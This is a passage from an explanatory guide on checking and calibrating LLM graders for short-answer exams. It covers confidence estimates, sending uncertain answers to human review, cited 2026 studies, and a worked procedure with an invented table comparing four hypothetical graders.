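At the middle threshold, the teacher would review 16 percent of the answers and find three-quarters of the large errors. Because there were only 12 large errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent. The researchers also used human scores for 796 of the exam's 976 answers to train the grader and set its confidence. Including the 29 answers the teacher would review from the remaining 180, people would score 85 percent of the exam. The method would save much more work on an exam with thousands of answers.

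A grader's confidence also needs adjusting for each exam. When Raikote and colleagues adjusted it using data from earlier years of the course, the grader was overconfident on the new exam. A grader with too little training on the course gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that only asked for them.

An earlier version of the system did well on average but was erratic on new questions. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, tested it on SciEntsBank questions that were not in the original training data, retraining it on corrected answers between batches. In each of three batches it accepted between 36 and 48 percent of its own scores, and the QWK of the accepted scores was .76, .41 and .72. In the second batch, a teacher would have kept many bad scores because the grader was confident about them.

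Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, found that a model's own confidence was not enough. They combined it with the length of the answer and a measure of how consistently people had scored similar answers. When the least certain 40 percent of answers were sent to people, the model's accuracy on the rest was about 90 percent, compared with 70 percent on all answers. This implies the model was right on only about 41 percent of the answers sent to people. The method needed about 456 scored answers to the same set of questions, so a new set would need its own scored answers.

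Calling the model several times on the same answer may be more useful for estimating how uncertain the grade is than for voting on it. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, conclude that using these estimates and having people regrade selected answers can make grading substantially more reliable. But repeated calls can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

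Gurin Schleifer and colleagues propose a simpler rule of accepting very high and very low scores and sending middling ones to people. Their evidence comes from answers that the *expert* scored as middling, but the rule uses the *grader's* score. On anaemia answers that met seven criteria, GPT-5.2 made 2.59 errors on average. If most of those errors gave unearned credit, many of these answers would get a 9 or 10 and nobody would check them.

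The rule would fail with Claude's results on that item. If Claude's errors on different criteria were independent, a perfect answer would have a 32 percent chance of getting 9 or 10, so most perfect answers would go to the teacher. A half-right answer, meaning one that met five criteria, would have a 10 percent chance. In a class with three half-right answers for every perfect one, nearly half of the high scores accepted from these two groups would belong to half-right answers.

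### A sequence for a new question

1. Score about 50 randomly chosen answers by hand before looking at the grader's scores. Have a second person score some of them, to check that the rubric is clear.
2. Run the grader on the same answers and compare its scores with yours, separately for weak, middling and strong answers. With an analytic rubric, also count unearned and missed credit for each criterion.
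3. Accept, calibrate, rewrite or withhold the grader, depending on the pattern of errors.
4. If you changed anything, test the new version on answers you haven't used yet.

This invented example has marks out of 10. The human averages are 2.0 for weak answers, 5.5 for middling ones and 8.8 for strong ones:

| Grader | Weak | Middling | Strong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 5.4 | 8.7 | Accept, if errors on individual answers are also small |
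| B | 0.9 | 4.4 | 7.8 | Calibrate by adding about one point, if the order is right |
| C | 2.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 | Rewrite the instructions for partly correct answers |
| D | 5.8 | 6.8 | 7.7 | Withhold |

Even if grader A makes no large errors on the 50 answers, it could still make them on up to 6 percent of all answers. That risk may be a reason to score more answers before accepting the grader for an exam, but it may be acceptable for a practice quiz.

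For grader C, the teacher reads the middling answers that got too much credit, looks for what they have in common and adds a rule about it. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* notes that human graders also revise their rubrics when unexpected kinds of answers appear. But more detail doesn't always help. In the study by Kucia and colleagues, giving Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric instead of a short prompt raised QWK from .53 to .60 for overall marks, but lowered it from .32 to .24 for six separate traits.

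If the grader's scores on different criteria rise and fall together too much, grading each criterion in a separate call may help. In Sunkavalli's test on 125 essays, separate calls roughly halved the excess correlation between criteria, from .31 to .16.

Grader D hardly distinguishes weak answers from strong ones, much like Claude on the anaemia item. Stretching its marks to cover the full range would also magnify its random errors. The teacher should check for a technical fault, such as mismatched answers. If there is none, the teacher should try another model or mark by hand.

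For a single class of 30, marking every answer by hand takes less work than this test. The test is worth running when hundreds of students answer the same question, or when a teacher reuses the question every year. The scored answers can then also serve as the fixed set for detecting the next model update.
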